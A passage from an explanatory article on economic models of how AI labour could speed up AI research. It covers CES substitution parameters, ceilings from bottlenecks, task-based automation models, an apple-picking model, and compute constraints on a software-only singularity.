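| -0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| -0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| -1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If AI labour grew 25-fold a year, it would reach the first column in under nine months, the third in a little over two years and the last in about three and a half.

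The top two rows differ by a factor of about two in the last column, much less than the other gaps in that column. When rho is above zero and N is very large, the human term is negligible and R is close to a^(1/rho) N. Effort then grows in proportion to AI labour, and rho affects only the constant a^(1/rho). At rho = 0.5 and N = 1,000, losing all its human researchers would reduce the laboratory's effort only from 266 to 250.

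In the bottom row, the first tenfold increase in AI labour raises effort to 1.8, close to the maximum that adding AI labour can produce. A further 10,000-fold increase raises it only to 2.0.

### The ceiling

When rho is below zero, the AI term in the bracket vanishes as N grows, and research effort approaches (1 - a)^(1/rho) H. Effort at the baseline, where N equals H, is H. Dividing by it gives the ceiling, the largest speed-up in effort that AI labour can produce while the human workforce stays fixed:

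ceiling = (1 - a)^(1/rho)

With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2^(1/|rho|). The next table lists the ceilings and how much AI labour it takes to get near them.

| rho | Ceiling | N/H for half the ceiling | N/H for 90 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| -0.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 340 |
| -0.2 | 32 | 14,000 | 230 million |
| -0.1 | 1,024 | 280 billion | 6 × 10^19 |

At rho = -1, the CES function becomes 1/R = a/N + (1 - a)/H. If 1/R is the time a project takes, the project has an AI part that takes a/N and a human part that takes (1 - a)/H, done one after the other. With a = 0.5, each part takes half of the project's time at the baseline. Infinitely fast AI eliminates only its own half, so research speed has a ceiling of twice the baseline. In computer science, Amdahl's law describes the same limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a program. For values of rho between -1 and 0, the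 bottleneck is weaker because extra AI labour makes up for some of the missing human labour.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to rho when rho is near zero, because rho is in the denominator of an exponent. Forethought gives the same ceilings for research labour held back by computing power, and adds one of 102 at rho = -0.15. Even an unusually precise estimate of rho, such as -0.15 give or take 0.05, would leave the ceiling anywhere from 32 to 1,024. This uncertainty matters less for forecasts of the next few years. The half-way column shows that at rho = -0.1, any amount of AI labour such a forecast would include leaves research speed far below the ceiling.

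The ceiling depends just as strongly on the weight a. At rho = -0.5 it is 1.2 if a = 0.1, 4 if a = 0.5, and 100 if a = 0.9. At rho = -0.2 the same three weights give 1.7, 32 and 100,000. The sign of rho therefore doesn't determine by itself whether AI will speed up research much. With a = 0.9 and rho = -0.5, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises effort 61-fold, despite the ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.1, which has no ceiling, the same increase only doubles effort. Effort in the Cobb-Douglas case would not match the other case until AI labour was about 10^20 times human labour.

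In the normalised form of the function, the ceiling on research speed is (1 - s)^(1/rho), where s is AI's share of research value at the baseline. A ceiling therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the baseline. At rho = -0.2, a laboratory that has reached N = 1,000 is already working 10.4 times faster than at the baseline, out of a maximum of 32, so it can speed up by a further factor of about 3. A forecaster who used that point as the baseline would report a ceiling of 3 for the same laboratory. The ceiling can also change for reasons other than the choice of baseline. In Tadepalli's model, it rises as AI becomes able to perform more of the research tasks.

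This ceiling limits the gains from a larger N, but not the gains from an improvement that multiplies all of R, such as better judgment about which experiments are worth running (research taste). *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model published online, relies on this distinction. In that model, further automation of coding matters less and less as computing power for experiments runs short, but improvements in research taste alone can make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. Exempting research taste from the ceiling is a strong assumption, and it accounts for much of the difference between such a model and a plain CES function.

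### What one more per cent of AI labour adds

The ceiling describes the far end of the curve. For the slope at any point, the useful quantity is the elasticity of research effort to AI labour, e, which is the percentage rise in R when N rises by 1 per cent. It equals the marginal product of AI labour multiplied by N/R:

e = a (R/N)^(1 - rho) × N/R = a (N/R)^rho

Replacing R^rho with the contents of the CES bracket gives

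e = a N^rho / [a N^rho + (1 - a) H^rho]

The corresponding elasticity for human labour is 1 - e. As N grows and H stays fixed, e rises towards 1 if rho is above zero, stays at a if rho is zero, and falls towards 0 if rho is below zero. Whitfill and Wu rely on the same pattern for labour and computing power, which is why the weight appears in their condition for explosive growth only in the Cobb-Douglas case.

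The fall of e towards zero can be slow. With a = 0.5 and rho = -0.2, e is 0.50 at the baseline, 0.39 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 1,000 and 0.09 at N = 100,000. With rho = -1 and the same a, e is already 0.09 at N = 10.

In a laboratory with N = 1,000, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 96 per cent at rho = 0.5 and 41 per cent at rho = 0. The gain falls to 14 per cent at rho = -0.2, 2 per cent at rho = -0.5 and almost nothing at rho = -1. At rho = -0.2, doubling the number of human researchers instead would raise effort by 73 per cent. So if the inputs are even mild complements, a laboratory with abundant AI gains more from hiring people than from adding AI.

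The elasticity e equals AI's share of research value, so a forecaster can in principle estimate it from a company's spending. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if the company does not minimise its costs, its spending shares still reflect its beliefs about what each input contributes. But they found almost no data on what AI companies spend on running models for their own research.

### From effort to the pace of progress

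If effort rises by some factor, progress speeds up by that factor raised to the power lambda. With lambda = 0.7, the 10.4-fold rise in effort at rho = -0.2 and N = 1,000 makes progress about 5.2 times as fast. The table applies the same conversion to two columns of the first table and to the ceilings.

| rho | Pace at N = 1,000 | Pace at N = 100,000 | Ceiling on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 1,900 | none |
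| 0.5 | 50 | 1,200 | none |
| 0 | 11 | 56 | none |
| -0.1 | 7.5 | 19 | 128 |
| -0.2 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 11 |
| -0.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| -1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A lambda of 0.7 shrinks large speed-ups the most. It reduces a speed-up of 500 to 78, but one of 2.0 only to 1.6. Forethought treats the output of the CES function as the pace of AI software progress, which is the same as setting lambda to 1. A lambda of 0.7 would lower its ceiling at rho = -0.2 from 32 to 11.

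A single observation of the pace of research can't determine both rho and lambda. Progress 5.2 times as fast at N = 1,000 fits rho = -0.2 with lambda = 0.7, but it fits Cobb-Douglas with lambda = 0.48 equally well. The first implies that hiring more people would help a great deal, while the second implies that AI and human labour face the same diminishing returns.

The top rows of the table assume a constant lambda, as do the speed-ups under the additive rule. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this assumption implausible. Trammell's example is doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

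Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work and combine the results. In AI research, this technology includes faster chips, which shorten experiments that must run in sequence, and better ways to coordinate large teams of AI agents.

This puts a ceiling on the pace of progress even at rho = 1. More human researchers would raise the CES ceiling in proportion, but they would not help a laboratory that already has more researchers than it can use at once. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, but that is weak evidence that it would keep up if research labour grew 100,000-fold in a few years. The figures of 1,200 and 1,900 are therefore best read as calculations rather than forecasts.

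### Why a speed-up fades

These speed-ups come from comparing different amounts of effort at the same level of technology, so they apply immediately after AI labour increases. As technology improves, the speed-up also depends on phi.

Suppose effort jumps from R0 to R and then stays there. The growth rate of technology jumps by a factor of (R/R0)^lambda and then, with phi below 1, falls in proportion to A^(phi - 1). It is back at its starting value once A has grown by a factor of

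(R/R0)^(lambda/(1 - phi))

Cunningham and colleagues call the exponent lambda/(1 - phi) the return to research. They estimate it at roughly 1 for AI algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. At that value, a 10.4-fold increase in effort raises algorithmic efficiency 10.4-fold before progress slows to its original pace.

How long progress takes to return to its starting pace depends on lambda and phi separately. If lambda is 0.7, phi is 0.3 and efficiency was tripling each year before the extra effort, progress is 5.2 times as fast at first and returns to the starting pace after about 12 or 13 months. Efficiency is still higher by then than it would have been at the old level of effort, which would have raised it only 2.3-fold.

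The economy-wide values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, lambda = 0.75 and phi = -1.4, imply a return of only 0.31. The same increase in effort makes progress 5.8 times as fast at first, but technology only doubles before growth returns to its original rate. If that rate were 2 per cent a year, the doubling would take about 17 years.

Research effort must keep growing to sustain the pace of research. Its growth rate is e times the growth rate of AI labour plus (1 - e) times that of human labour. When rho is below zero, e tends to zero as AI labour outgrows human labour, so the growth of research effort eventually depends only on growth in the human workforce, even if AI labour keeps multiplying 25-fold a year.

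### How little the first tenfold increase reveals

A tenfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by a factor of 3.2 if rho = 0 and 2.8 if rho = -0.2. With lambda at 0.7, progress is about 10 per cent faster in the first case, a difference that would be hard to detect in any real laboratory. After a 100,000-fold increase in AI labour, research effort is 16 times greater with rho = 0 than with rho = -0.2.

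A small error in the weight a can completely hide the early difference between the two models. With rho = -0.2 and a = 0.56, a tenfold increase in AI labour gives a speed-up of 3.2, the same as Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5. After a 100,000-fold increase, the speed-up is 33 with rho = -0.2 and 316 with Cobb-Douglas. A company could find that both models fit its first months of rapid AI growth equally well, even though their later forecasts differ almost tenfold.

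Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies the CES function to coding data from Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa combines coding and all other research work in a CES function with a weight of 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Cobb-Douglas (rho = 0) then implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The factor is 2.75 at rho = -1 and 2.91 at rho = 0.5.

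Kwa doubts the eightfold figure, because AI-written code may be longer or less useful than the code people used to write, and settles on a factor of about 2.5. Overall progress would speed up less than researchers' output, because it also depends on computing power. On one estimate that Kwa cites, speeding up researchers' output by a factor of 2.83 would speed up research and development by a factor of 1.77.

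The close agreement across values of rho is partly luck. If coding and other work are complements, researchers move time out of coding as AI speeds it up, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding much more than eight times as fast. The extra time spent on other work raises researchers' overall output and offsets most of the loss from the bottleneck. If the two are substitutes, researchers move time into coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the same rise in code output. Kwa calculates that, near rho = 0, these effects cancel when code output has risen by a factor of e^2 (where e is the base of natural logarithms), or about 7.4. With larger increases, the results diverge. In Kwa's equations, a hundredfold rise in code output would mean a 3.8-fold rise in each researcher's output at rho = -1, a tenfold rise at rho = 0 and a 26-fold rise at rho =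 0.5.

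## Substitution between research tasks

In the two-input CES function, rho measures how well AI labour as a whole replaces human labour as a whole. This is hard to judge because an AI system might replace people completely at writing test code and not at all at choosing experiments, and the average would change with every new model. The task-based CES function splits research into many tasks, and its rho measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. A separate parameter, m, gives the share of tasks that AI can perform.

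### Research as a continuum of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), built this version from models of factory automation, in which machines take over one task after another. They point out that machines already perform many research tasks, such as sequencing genomes, analysing data and solving equations. AI would continue the automation that began at least 200 years ago.

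Each task has a position i on a line from 0 to 1, so a share of the tasks is a length on that line. If r(i) is the labour on task i, research effort is

R = [∫ r(i)^rho di]^(1/rho)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This is a CES function with infinitely many inputs of equal weight. The equal weights are less restrictive than they sound. A laboratory without AI would spread its people evenly along the line, so work that took a tenth of researchers' time before AI occupies a tenth of the line. The share m is therefore a share of human research time, not a count of items on a list.

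Aghion and colleagues assume that rho is below zero, so the tasks are gross complements. They argue that if rho were above zero, researchers would not be necessary, and the accumulation of machines alone would make growth explode even if automation had stopped. This is a reason to doubt that rho is positive, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far below zero rho is.

In their model, machines do all the work on automated tasks and people do the rest. Tadepalli replaces the machines with AI labour and lets people work on any task. AI can perform the tasks from 0 to m and is a perfect substitute for people on them, so r(i) for these tasks is the sum of human and AI labour. On the tasks from m to 1, r(i) is human labour only.

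### How the laboratory divides the work

Suppose a laboratory assigns H researchers and N units of AI labour to tasks to maximise R. One more unit of labour on task i adds (R/r(i))^(1 - rho) to research effort, an amount that is larger when r(i) is smaller. The laboratory therefore gains by moving labour from well-staffed tasks to thinly staffed ones wherever it can.

It should spread the AI labour evenly over the tasks that AI can perform, which puts N/m on each. If all the people work on the remaining tasks, each of those gets H/(1 - m). Substituting these amounts into the integral gives

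R = [m (N/m)^rho + (1 - m) (H/(1 - m))^rho]^(1/rho)

This is the two-input CES function with a weight of m, except that its inputs are labour per task instead of total labour. Collecting the powers of m and 1 - m gives Tadepalli's version:

R = [m^(1 - rho) N^rho + (1 - m)^(1 - rho) H^rho]^(1/rho)

It remains to check whether all the people should stay on the human-only tasks. Moving one of them to the AI tasks raises R if those tasks have less labour each, which means that N/m is below H/(1 - m). Multiplying out, this is the same as m being above N/(H + N). In that case people move over until every task has the same amount of labour. The line has a total length of 1, so that amount is H + N, and

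R = H + N

The first formula holds when m is below N/(H + N), and the second holds when m is above it. The two are equal at the boundary.

Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and an AI that can perform half of the research tasks. With 100 units of AI labour, 450 people work alongside the AI and 550 work on the other half of the tasks, so each half has 550 units of labour and research effort is 1,100. With 10,000 units of AI labour, all 1,000 people work on the tasks the AI can't perform. Dividing the labour in each half by its share of the tasks gives 20,000 for the AI tasks and 2,000 for the human-only tasks. At rho = -1, research effort is the harmonic mean of these two figures, about 3,640.

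The elasticity between AI and human labour therefore changes as N grows, even though the elasticity between tasks is constant. Until N reaches mH/(1 - m), which is H for m = 0.5 and 9H for m = 0.9, an extra unit of AI labour adds exactly as much research output as an extra researcher. Beyond that point, the elasticity between AI and human labour equals the elasticity between tasks.

As rho tends to zero, the first formula tends to (N/m)^m (H/(1 - m))^(1 - m), which is Cobb-Douglas multiplied by a constant between 1 and 2. The exponent on AI labour is m, the share of tasks AI can perform. This gives the weight "a" a concrete meaning that it lacks in the two-input function.

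Automating more tasks concentrates people on fewer tasks but spreads a given amount of AI labour over more of them. Aghion and colleagues show that when rho is below zero, automation acts as if it made labour more productive and machines less productive. The net effect is positive only if each automated task has more machine input than each remaining task has labour, which is the same condition that keeps researchers in Tadepalli's model on the human-only tasks. Once m passes N/(H + N), further automation does not increase research effort until the laboratory has more AI labour. Research effort can never exceed H + N, however many tasks AI can perform.

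### The ceiling when people can move

If m stays fixed and AI labour grows without limit, the AI term disappears and research effort approaches

H (1 - m)^(-(1 - rho)/|rho|)

The exponent's size, (1 - rho)/|rho|, equals 1 + 1/|rho|. The ceiling in the two-input function with a = m is H (1 - m)^(-1/|rho|), so the task-based ceiling is higher by a factor of 1/(1 - m). The table gives the task-based ceiling as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

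| Share of tasks AI can perform (m) | rho = -1 | rho = -0.5 | rho = -0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The two-input ceilings are lower by a factor of 2 in the first row, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. The reason is easiest to see at rho = -1 and m = 0.5. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast AI removes half of the project's time, which doubles its speed. But the people who used to do that half can now move to the other half, which doubles the number of people working on it and doubles the speed again.

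This second doubling depends on people being able to switch tasks. If a laboratory's programmers could not design experiments or judge results, the human-only tasks would have no more labour than before, and the ceiling would equal the two-input value. In practice, some would retrain well and others badly, so the true ceiling probably lies between the two values. The difference matters most at high m, where the model assigns the whole workforce to the last 1 per cent of the work.

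Approaching the largest ceilings would also take more AI labour than anyone is likely to have. The next table gives research effort at rho = -0.5 as a multiple of H.

| m | N = 10 H | N = 1,000 H | N = 100,000 H | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 291 | 849 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 968 | 59,000 | 1 million |

With ten units of AI labour per researcher, raising the share of tasks AI can perform (m) from 90 to 99 per cent has almost no effect on research effort. With 1,000 units, the same change more than triples research effort, a bigger gain than the laboratory would get from a hundredfold increase in AI labour at m = 0.9. A forecaster who is confident about N and rho but unsure of m would therefore still have a very wide forecast. At rho = -0.5, for example, raising m from 98 to 99 per cent raises the ceiling eightfold.

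In this version, an additional human researcher becomes extremely valuable before human researchers become unnecessary. At m = 0.9, rho = -0.5 and N = 1,000 H, hiring one more researcher adds as much research effort as 157 researchers would produce without AI. Adding one more unit of AI labour adds only as much as 0.13 researchers would produce without AI.

Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where automation continues indefinitely but never covers every task. If machines take over a tenth of the tasks people still do each year, then at rho = -1 the ceiling rises by 23 per cent a year with no new researchers, because the same people concentrate on a shrinking part of the work. If machine input grows faster than the ceiling, research effort eventually grows as fast as the ceiling, so a fixed human workforce does not by itself stop research effort from growing. Their model assumes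 the pace of automation, whereas in Tadepalli's model it depends on AI progress.

### Research without AI

The task-based version avoids the two-input function's problem with zero AI labour. When N = 0, the boundary N/(H + N) is also zero, so any positive m is above it and R = H.

With 1,000 researchers, a = 0.1 and rho = -0.5, research effort in the two-input function falls from 676 to 61 when AI labour falls from 100 units to one. In the task-based function, with m = 0.1 in place of a = 0.1, it falls from 1,100 to 1,001.

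Better AI also no longer reduces research effort. With 200 units of AI labour, doubling m from 0.1 to 0.2 raises research effort from 1,170 to 1,200, whereas doubling the weight a from 0.1 to 0.2 in the two-input function lowers it from 792 to 643.

The task-based function also requires people for research until m reaches 1, whereas it never requires AI. With no people and m below 1, some tasks have no labour, so research effort is zero.

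Research without AI is a natural baseline, so the model does not need one at which AI already does some research. The difficulty is now measuring m and N. A unit of AI labour must now match one researcher on the tasks AI can perform, which is easier to test than its contribution to research as a whole.

### A fixed budget

Tadepalli keeps the number of researchers fixed. Many laboratories instead have a fixed budget and can move money saved on one task to another. Benjamin Jones analyses this case in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025).

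His model has three main quantities. The first is the share of research tasks that machines perform, which takes the place of m but covers microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The second is the machines' average productivity at those tasks, and the third is the strength of bottlenecks, which is rho. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it gets more work per dollar from the machine than from a person. A task that machines can perform therefore doesn't count towards m if using them is too expensive, and a fall in the price of AI can raise m even if its abilities stay the same.

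The laboratory takes wages and machine prices as given and divides its budget to make progress as fast as possible. A 1 per cent rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by s per cent, where s is the machines' share of research spending. In American and OECD figures, labour's share is around two thirds, so s is about one third. Jones notes that even this overstates AI's share, since the other third includes buildings and materials.

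For large improvements the gain is smaller than this elasticity suggests, because s falls as machines get better. If machine productivity rises by a factor of k, the speed-up is

[s k^(-b) + 1 - s]^(-1/b), with b = rho/(rho - 1)

As k grows without limit, this approaches (1 - s)^(-1/b). Since 1/b equals (1 - rho)/|rho|, the limit is Tadepalli's ceiling with the machines' share of spending in place of their share of tasks. The two shares can differ greatly, since machines much cheaper than people may perform half of the tasks for a third of the budget or less.

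In Jones's numerical examples, machines initially perform half of the tasks for a third of the budget, and rho = -1. The last column uses the same formulas with rho = -0.5.

| Change | Speed-up at rho = -1 | Speed-up at rho = -0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite productivity on all current machine tasks | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Infinite productivity on half of the current machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| Machines take over all human tasks at their current productivity | 2.25 | 3.4 |
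| Machines take over 25 per cent of human tasks, with infinite productivity | 4 | 8 |
| Machines take over 90 per cent of human tasks, with infinite productivity | 225 | 3,375 |

Even perfect machines achieve little in the first two rows, where they do only the tasks that machines already do. The second row is the more realistic of the two for AI, because it leaves half of those tasks to telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment that better software would not replace.

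Part of the gain in the first row comes from hiring. Infinitely productive machines cost nothing per unit of work, so the laboratory spends the freed third of its budget on 50 per cent more researchers. If it could not find them, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 2.25. One laboratory can probably hire enough researchers to reach 2.25, but if all laboratories tried this at once, they would push up wages, which the model holds fixed.

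In the third row, complete automation gives a speed-up of only 2.25 because the machines are no better than before. If they had been barely worth using, complete automation would produce no speed-up. Very large effects require AI to both take over most of the human tasks and perform them far more cheaply.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. At rho = -1, this is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks that people now perform, however productive the machines are. Machines need to become about 100 times as productive if they take over 60 per cent of these tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they take over 80 per cent. These thresholds depend on rho, and Jones bases his value of rho on a study of research teams. At rho = -0.5, the minimum in his formula is about 30 per cent of the tasks.

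Even the 1.44 in the table would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that increasing annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent would raise living standards about 50-fold over 150 years. At 1.8 per cent, they would rise about 15-fold.

### Which fields have bottlenecks

The same AI can have very different effects in different fields. Jones expects the largest effects in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments. AlphaFold solved an important problem in biology by predicting the shapes of proteins, but a drug designer needs to know many other things as well.

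He also argues from history that bottlenecks are strong. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime, but a computer does it in a minute. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight by a similarly large factor. Yet he sees no comparable jump in the pace of economics, astronomy or medicine.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Jones concedes in a 2026 talk that it is hard to measure how quickly understanding advances in economics. Also, if each discovery makes the next one harder, a real speed-up from computers would have faded over the decades since they arrived. Slow progress today could then reflect a low phi as much as a low rho.

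In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) illustrates the point with cancer research in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks while the other half stay as they were. The unchanged tasks are a bottleneck, so research goes only twice as fast (the harmonic mean of one and infinity is two). However, the example leaves the freed resources idle. If the laboratory moved the freed half of its budget to the other tasks, the same formula would give a speed-up of four.

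Faster research in one field may also do little for the economy as a whole, which Jones calls the "double bottleneck" problem. If people need food, housing, transport and medical care together, overall growth depends most on the sectors that improve slowly. AI would therefore have to overcome the bottlenecks in most kinds of research, not only those done entirely on a computer.

### Quality and quantity

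A model that measures all research labour in one unit assumes that enough first-year students can replace Alec Radford. Tadepalli developed the task-based model of AI research partly in response to objections to this assumption. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* quotes the economist Sherwin Rosen making a similar point about singers, that hearing a series of mediocre ones is no substitute for a single outstanding performance.

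The task-based version answers the objection for AI models that differ in which tasks they can perform. A weak model might be able to perform half of the tasks and a strong one 99 per cent. At rho = -0.5, unlimited copies of the weak model raise research effort to at most 8H. The strong model reaches 8H with seven units of AI labour per researcher.

The model does not answer the objection for human researchers, because it assumes that every researcher can perform every task equally well. A large enough group of students could therefore still match Radford. One could extend the model by giving each person a range of tasks, as it does for AI, but then the number of researchers H would no longer be enough to describe the workforce.

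The model still treats the quality and quantity of AI work as interchangeable within a single task. As Tadepalli acknowledges, an AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at low cost. This assumption is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. Many adequate unit tests, for example, might well be worth as much as a few excellent ones. The assumption is much less plausible for proving a difficult theorem, where a hundred failed attempts may be worth nothing.

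The assumption matters most for skills beyond the human level. In the model, m covers only tasks that people can also perform, and AI that outperforms the best people at one of them is treated as supplying more labour on that task. When rho is below zero, extra labour on a well-staffed task adds little. If AI took over only the choice of research directions, and this were a tenth of the work, even infinitely good choices would raise research effort by no more than 23 per cent at rho = -1.

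That seems too low. Choosing better research directions could make all the other work more valuable, since fewer people would spend months on experiments that lead nowhere. Tadepalli notes that the model leaves out superhuman research taste. At the other extreme, taste multiplies the output of everything else in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Some of the disagreement between forecasts therefore comes from where modellers put taste in the equation, and estimating rho would not resolve it.

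### Picking apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) represents AI's limited ability by dividing discoveries, rather than research tasks, into those AI can make and those it can't. It compares research to picking apples from a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, while AI agents (AI systems that work on their own) are cheaper and faster but can reach only the lower branches.

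Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let x and y be the amounts of human and agent effort, each multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

q e^(-(x + y)) + (1 - q) e^(-x)

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and humans can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only humans can reach. Suppose the low apples are 20 per cent of the total. Each week, an agent picks half of the remaining low apples, while a human picks a tenth of all remaining apples. Starting from a full tree, each picks 10 per cent of the apples in the first week, so an agent seems to be as good as a human. After two weeks, the human has picked 19 per cent and the agent only 15 per cent, and no number of agents can pick more than 20 per cent.

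The value of an agent's work therefore depends on what agents have already done. In the example, a week of agent work is worth a week of human work on an untouched problem, but much less on one that another agent has just finished. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, from a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agent a second time would not double the improvement.

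The best strategy is to use agents first and switch to people once another dollar spent on agents yields no more progress than a dollar spent on people. Each new generation of agents then brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue to make progress at their old proportional rate. In the standard models, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research at any given level of technology. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to be smoother in practice, since companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to optimise.

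They support the distinction between low and high apples with a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized language model as quickly as possible. By early 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new optimiser from original human research, cut the time by 21 per cent in one step. Two contributions made with AI were standard programming improvements that each cut it by about 1 per cent.

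The comparison is between one of the best human ideas and a few AI contributions that came late, when little was left to gain. It also doesn't cover agents released since. In a separate experiment from March 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes over two days to a similar training program, which he had already tuned by hand. The agent found about 20 changes that worked and shortened training by about 11 per cent.

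The two models also differ in how AI affects the value of a human researcher. In the CES function, more AI labour makes each person more productive whenever rho is below 1. In the apple-picking model, agents leave fewer apples on the tree, so a person finds fewer in the next hour of work than they otherwise would. Human productivity stays the same when measured as a percentage of the apples that remain.

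Each model may fit a different kind of research. A drug trial or a new training run produces nothing until every step is done, so an AI that can do 90 per cent of the steps still depends on people for the rest. Improving an existing program is closer to the apple-picking model, since an agent that finds a faster way to run one part makes progress without human help. The task-based CES function doesn't allow for this, because its research effort is zero when m is below 1 and there are no people. But Cunningham and Shetty leave out how AI helps people who are still doing the work, which is the main subject of the task-based models.

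## Computing power as the other input

Much of the published argument about rho concerns a different pair of inputs: thinking labour (human and AI combined) and the computing power needed to test ideas. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training some models, and adding human or AI researchers does not supply the chips for that. If thinking labour and computing power are gross complements, a company could have an AI that replaces its researchers perfectly and still get only a modest speed-up.

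The amount of AI labour, N, already includes inference compute, but AI companies also need training compute to build the models they release and experimental compute to test research ideas. Tadepalli warns that the task-based model of AI research leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. AI labour used very little of this compute until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

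### One CES function inside another

A nested CES function keeps the two kinds of substitution apart. An inner function combines AI labour N and human labour H into thinking labour L, and an outer function combines L with experimental compute E:

L = [a N^rho_in + (1 - a) H^rho_in]^(1/rho_in)

R = [b L^rho_out + (1 - b) E^rho_out]^(1/rho_out)

The weight b plays the same role in the outer function as a does in the inner one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same structure for the whole economy, with physical capital, including chips and robots, in place of E. It sets the outer exponent below zero and lets the inner exponent take different values, on the expectation that AI will progress from a tool that complements people to a substitute for them in all essential tasks. An earlier model, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed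 a Cobb-Douglas function of compute and human scientists.

Whitfill and Wu assume perfect substitution in the inner function, so L = H + N. The table uses the same assumption. It starts from a laboratory with no AI labour, where H, E and R are all 1 and b is 0.5, then adds AI labour but no chips for experiments.

| AI labour (N) | Thinking labour (L) | R at rho_out = 0 | R at rho_out = -0.2 | R at rho_out = -0.4 |
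|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| 99,999 | 100,000 | 316 | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Although AI replaces people perfectly in every row, research in the last column never gets six times as fast. At L = 1,000 in that column, doubling thinking labour raises research effort by 4 per cent, whether the new workers are people or AI copies, while doubling experimental compute raises it by 91 per cent. A laboratory with plenty of AI should therefore buy chips here, whereas in the two-input function with a negative rho it should hire people.

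The inner function can also impose a ceiling. Suppose rho_in is -1, a is 0.5, and the laboratory starts with equal amounts of AI and human labour. Adding more AI can then no more than double thinking labour. That limits the speed-up in research effort to a factor of 1.4 if rho_out is -0.4, and to 1.5 even if chips and thinking are perfect substitutes. An estimate of "rho for AI research" is therefore of little use until we know which pair of inputs it describes.

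The laboratory could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. The ceiling is proportional to experimental compute, so if experiments already use nine tenths of the chips, giving them the rest raises the ceiling by only 11 per cent.

### Epoch AI's argument

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for a compute bottleneck in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They start from Epoch AI's earlier finding that if research effort were the only input, a software-only singularity (runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips) would be about as likely as not. They think effort is not the only input, and their argument has four steps:

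1. AI research needs data from experiments as well as thinking, and the two are complements to some degree.
2. If they are gross complements, acceleration can last only until experimental compute runs short.
3. Nobody has a good estimate of sigma for this pair, so estimates from other industries should guide us. In American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval put the sigma between capital and labour at 0.7.
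4. With a sigma of 0.7, the acceleration would fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

For the first step, Epoch AI notes that among the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. It concedes that this evidence can't establish how complementary the inputs are. Heavy investment could also have driven both trends.

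The second step follows from rho being negative. A company that hit the limit would need more chips, and AI could help it get them faster only if the semiconductor industry, and probably its suppliers too, used AI widely.

The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. A factory's machines and an AI company's test runs are both capital, but it is not clear that they have anything else in common. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low-quality and do not rule out a sigma of 1 or more. They conclude only that a software-only singularity is unlikely by default.

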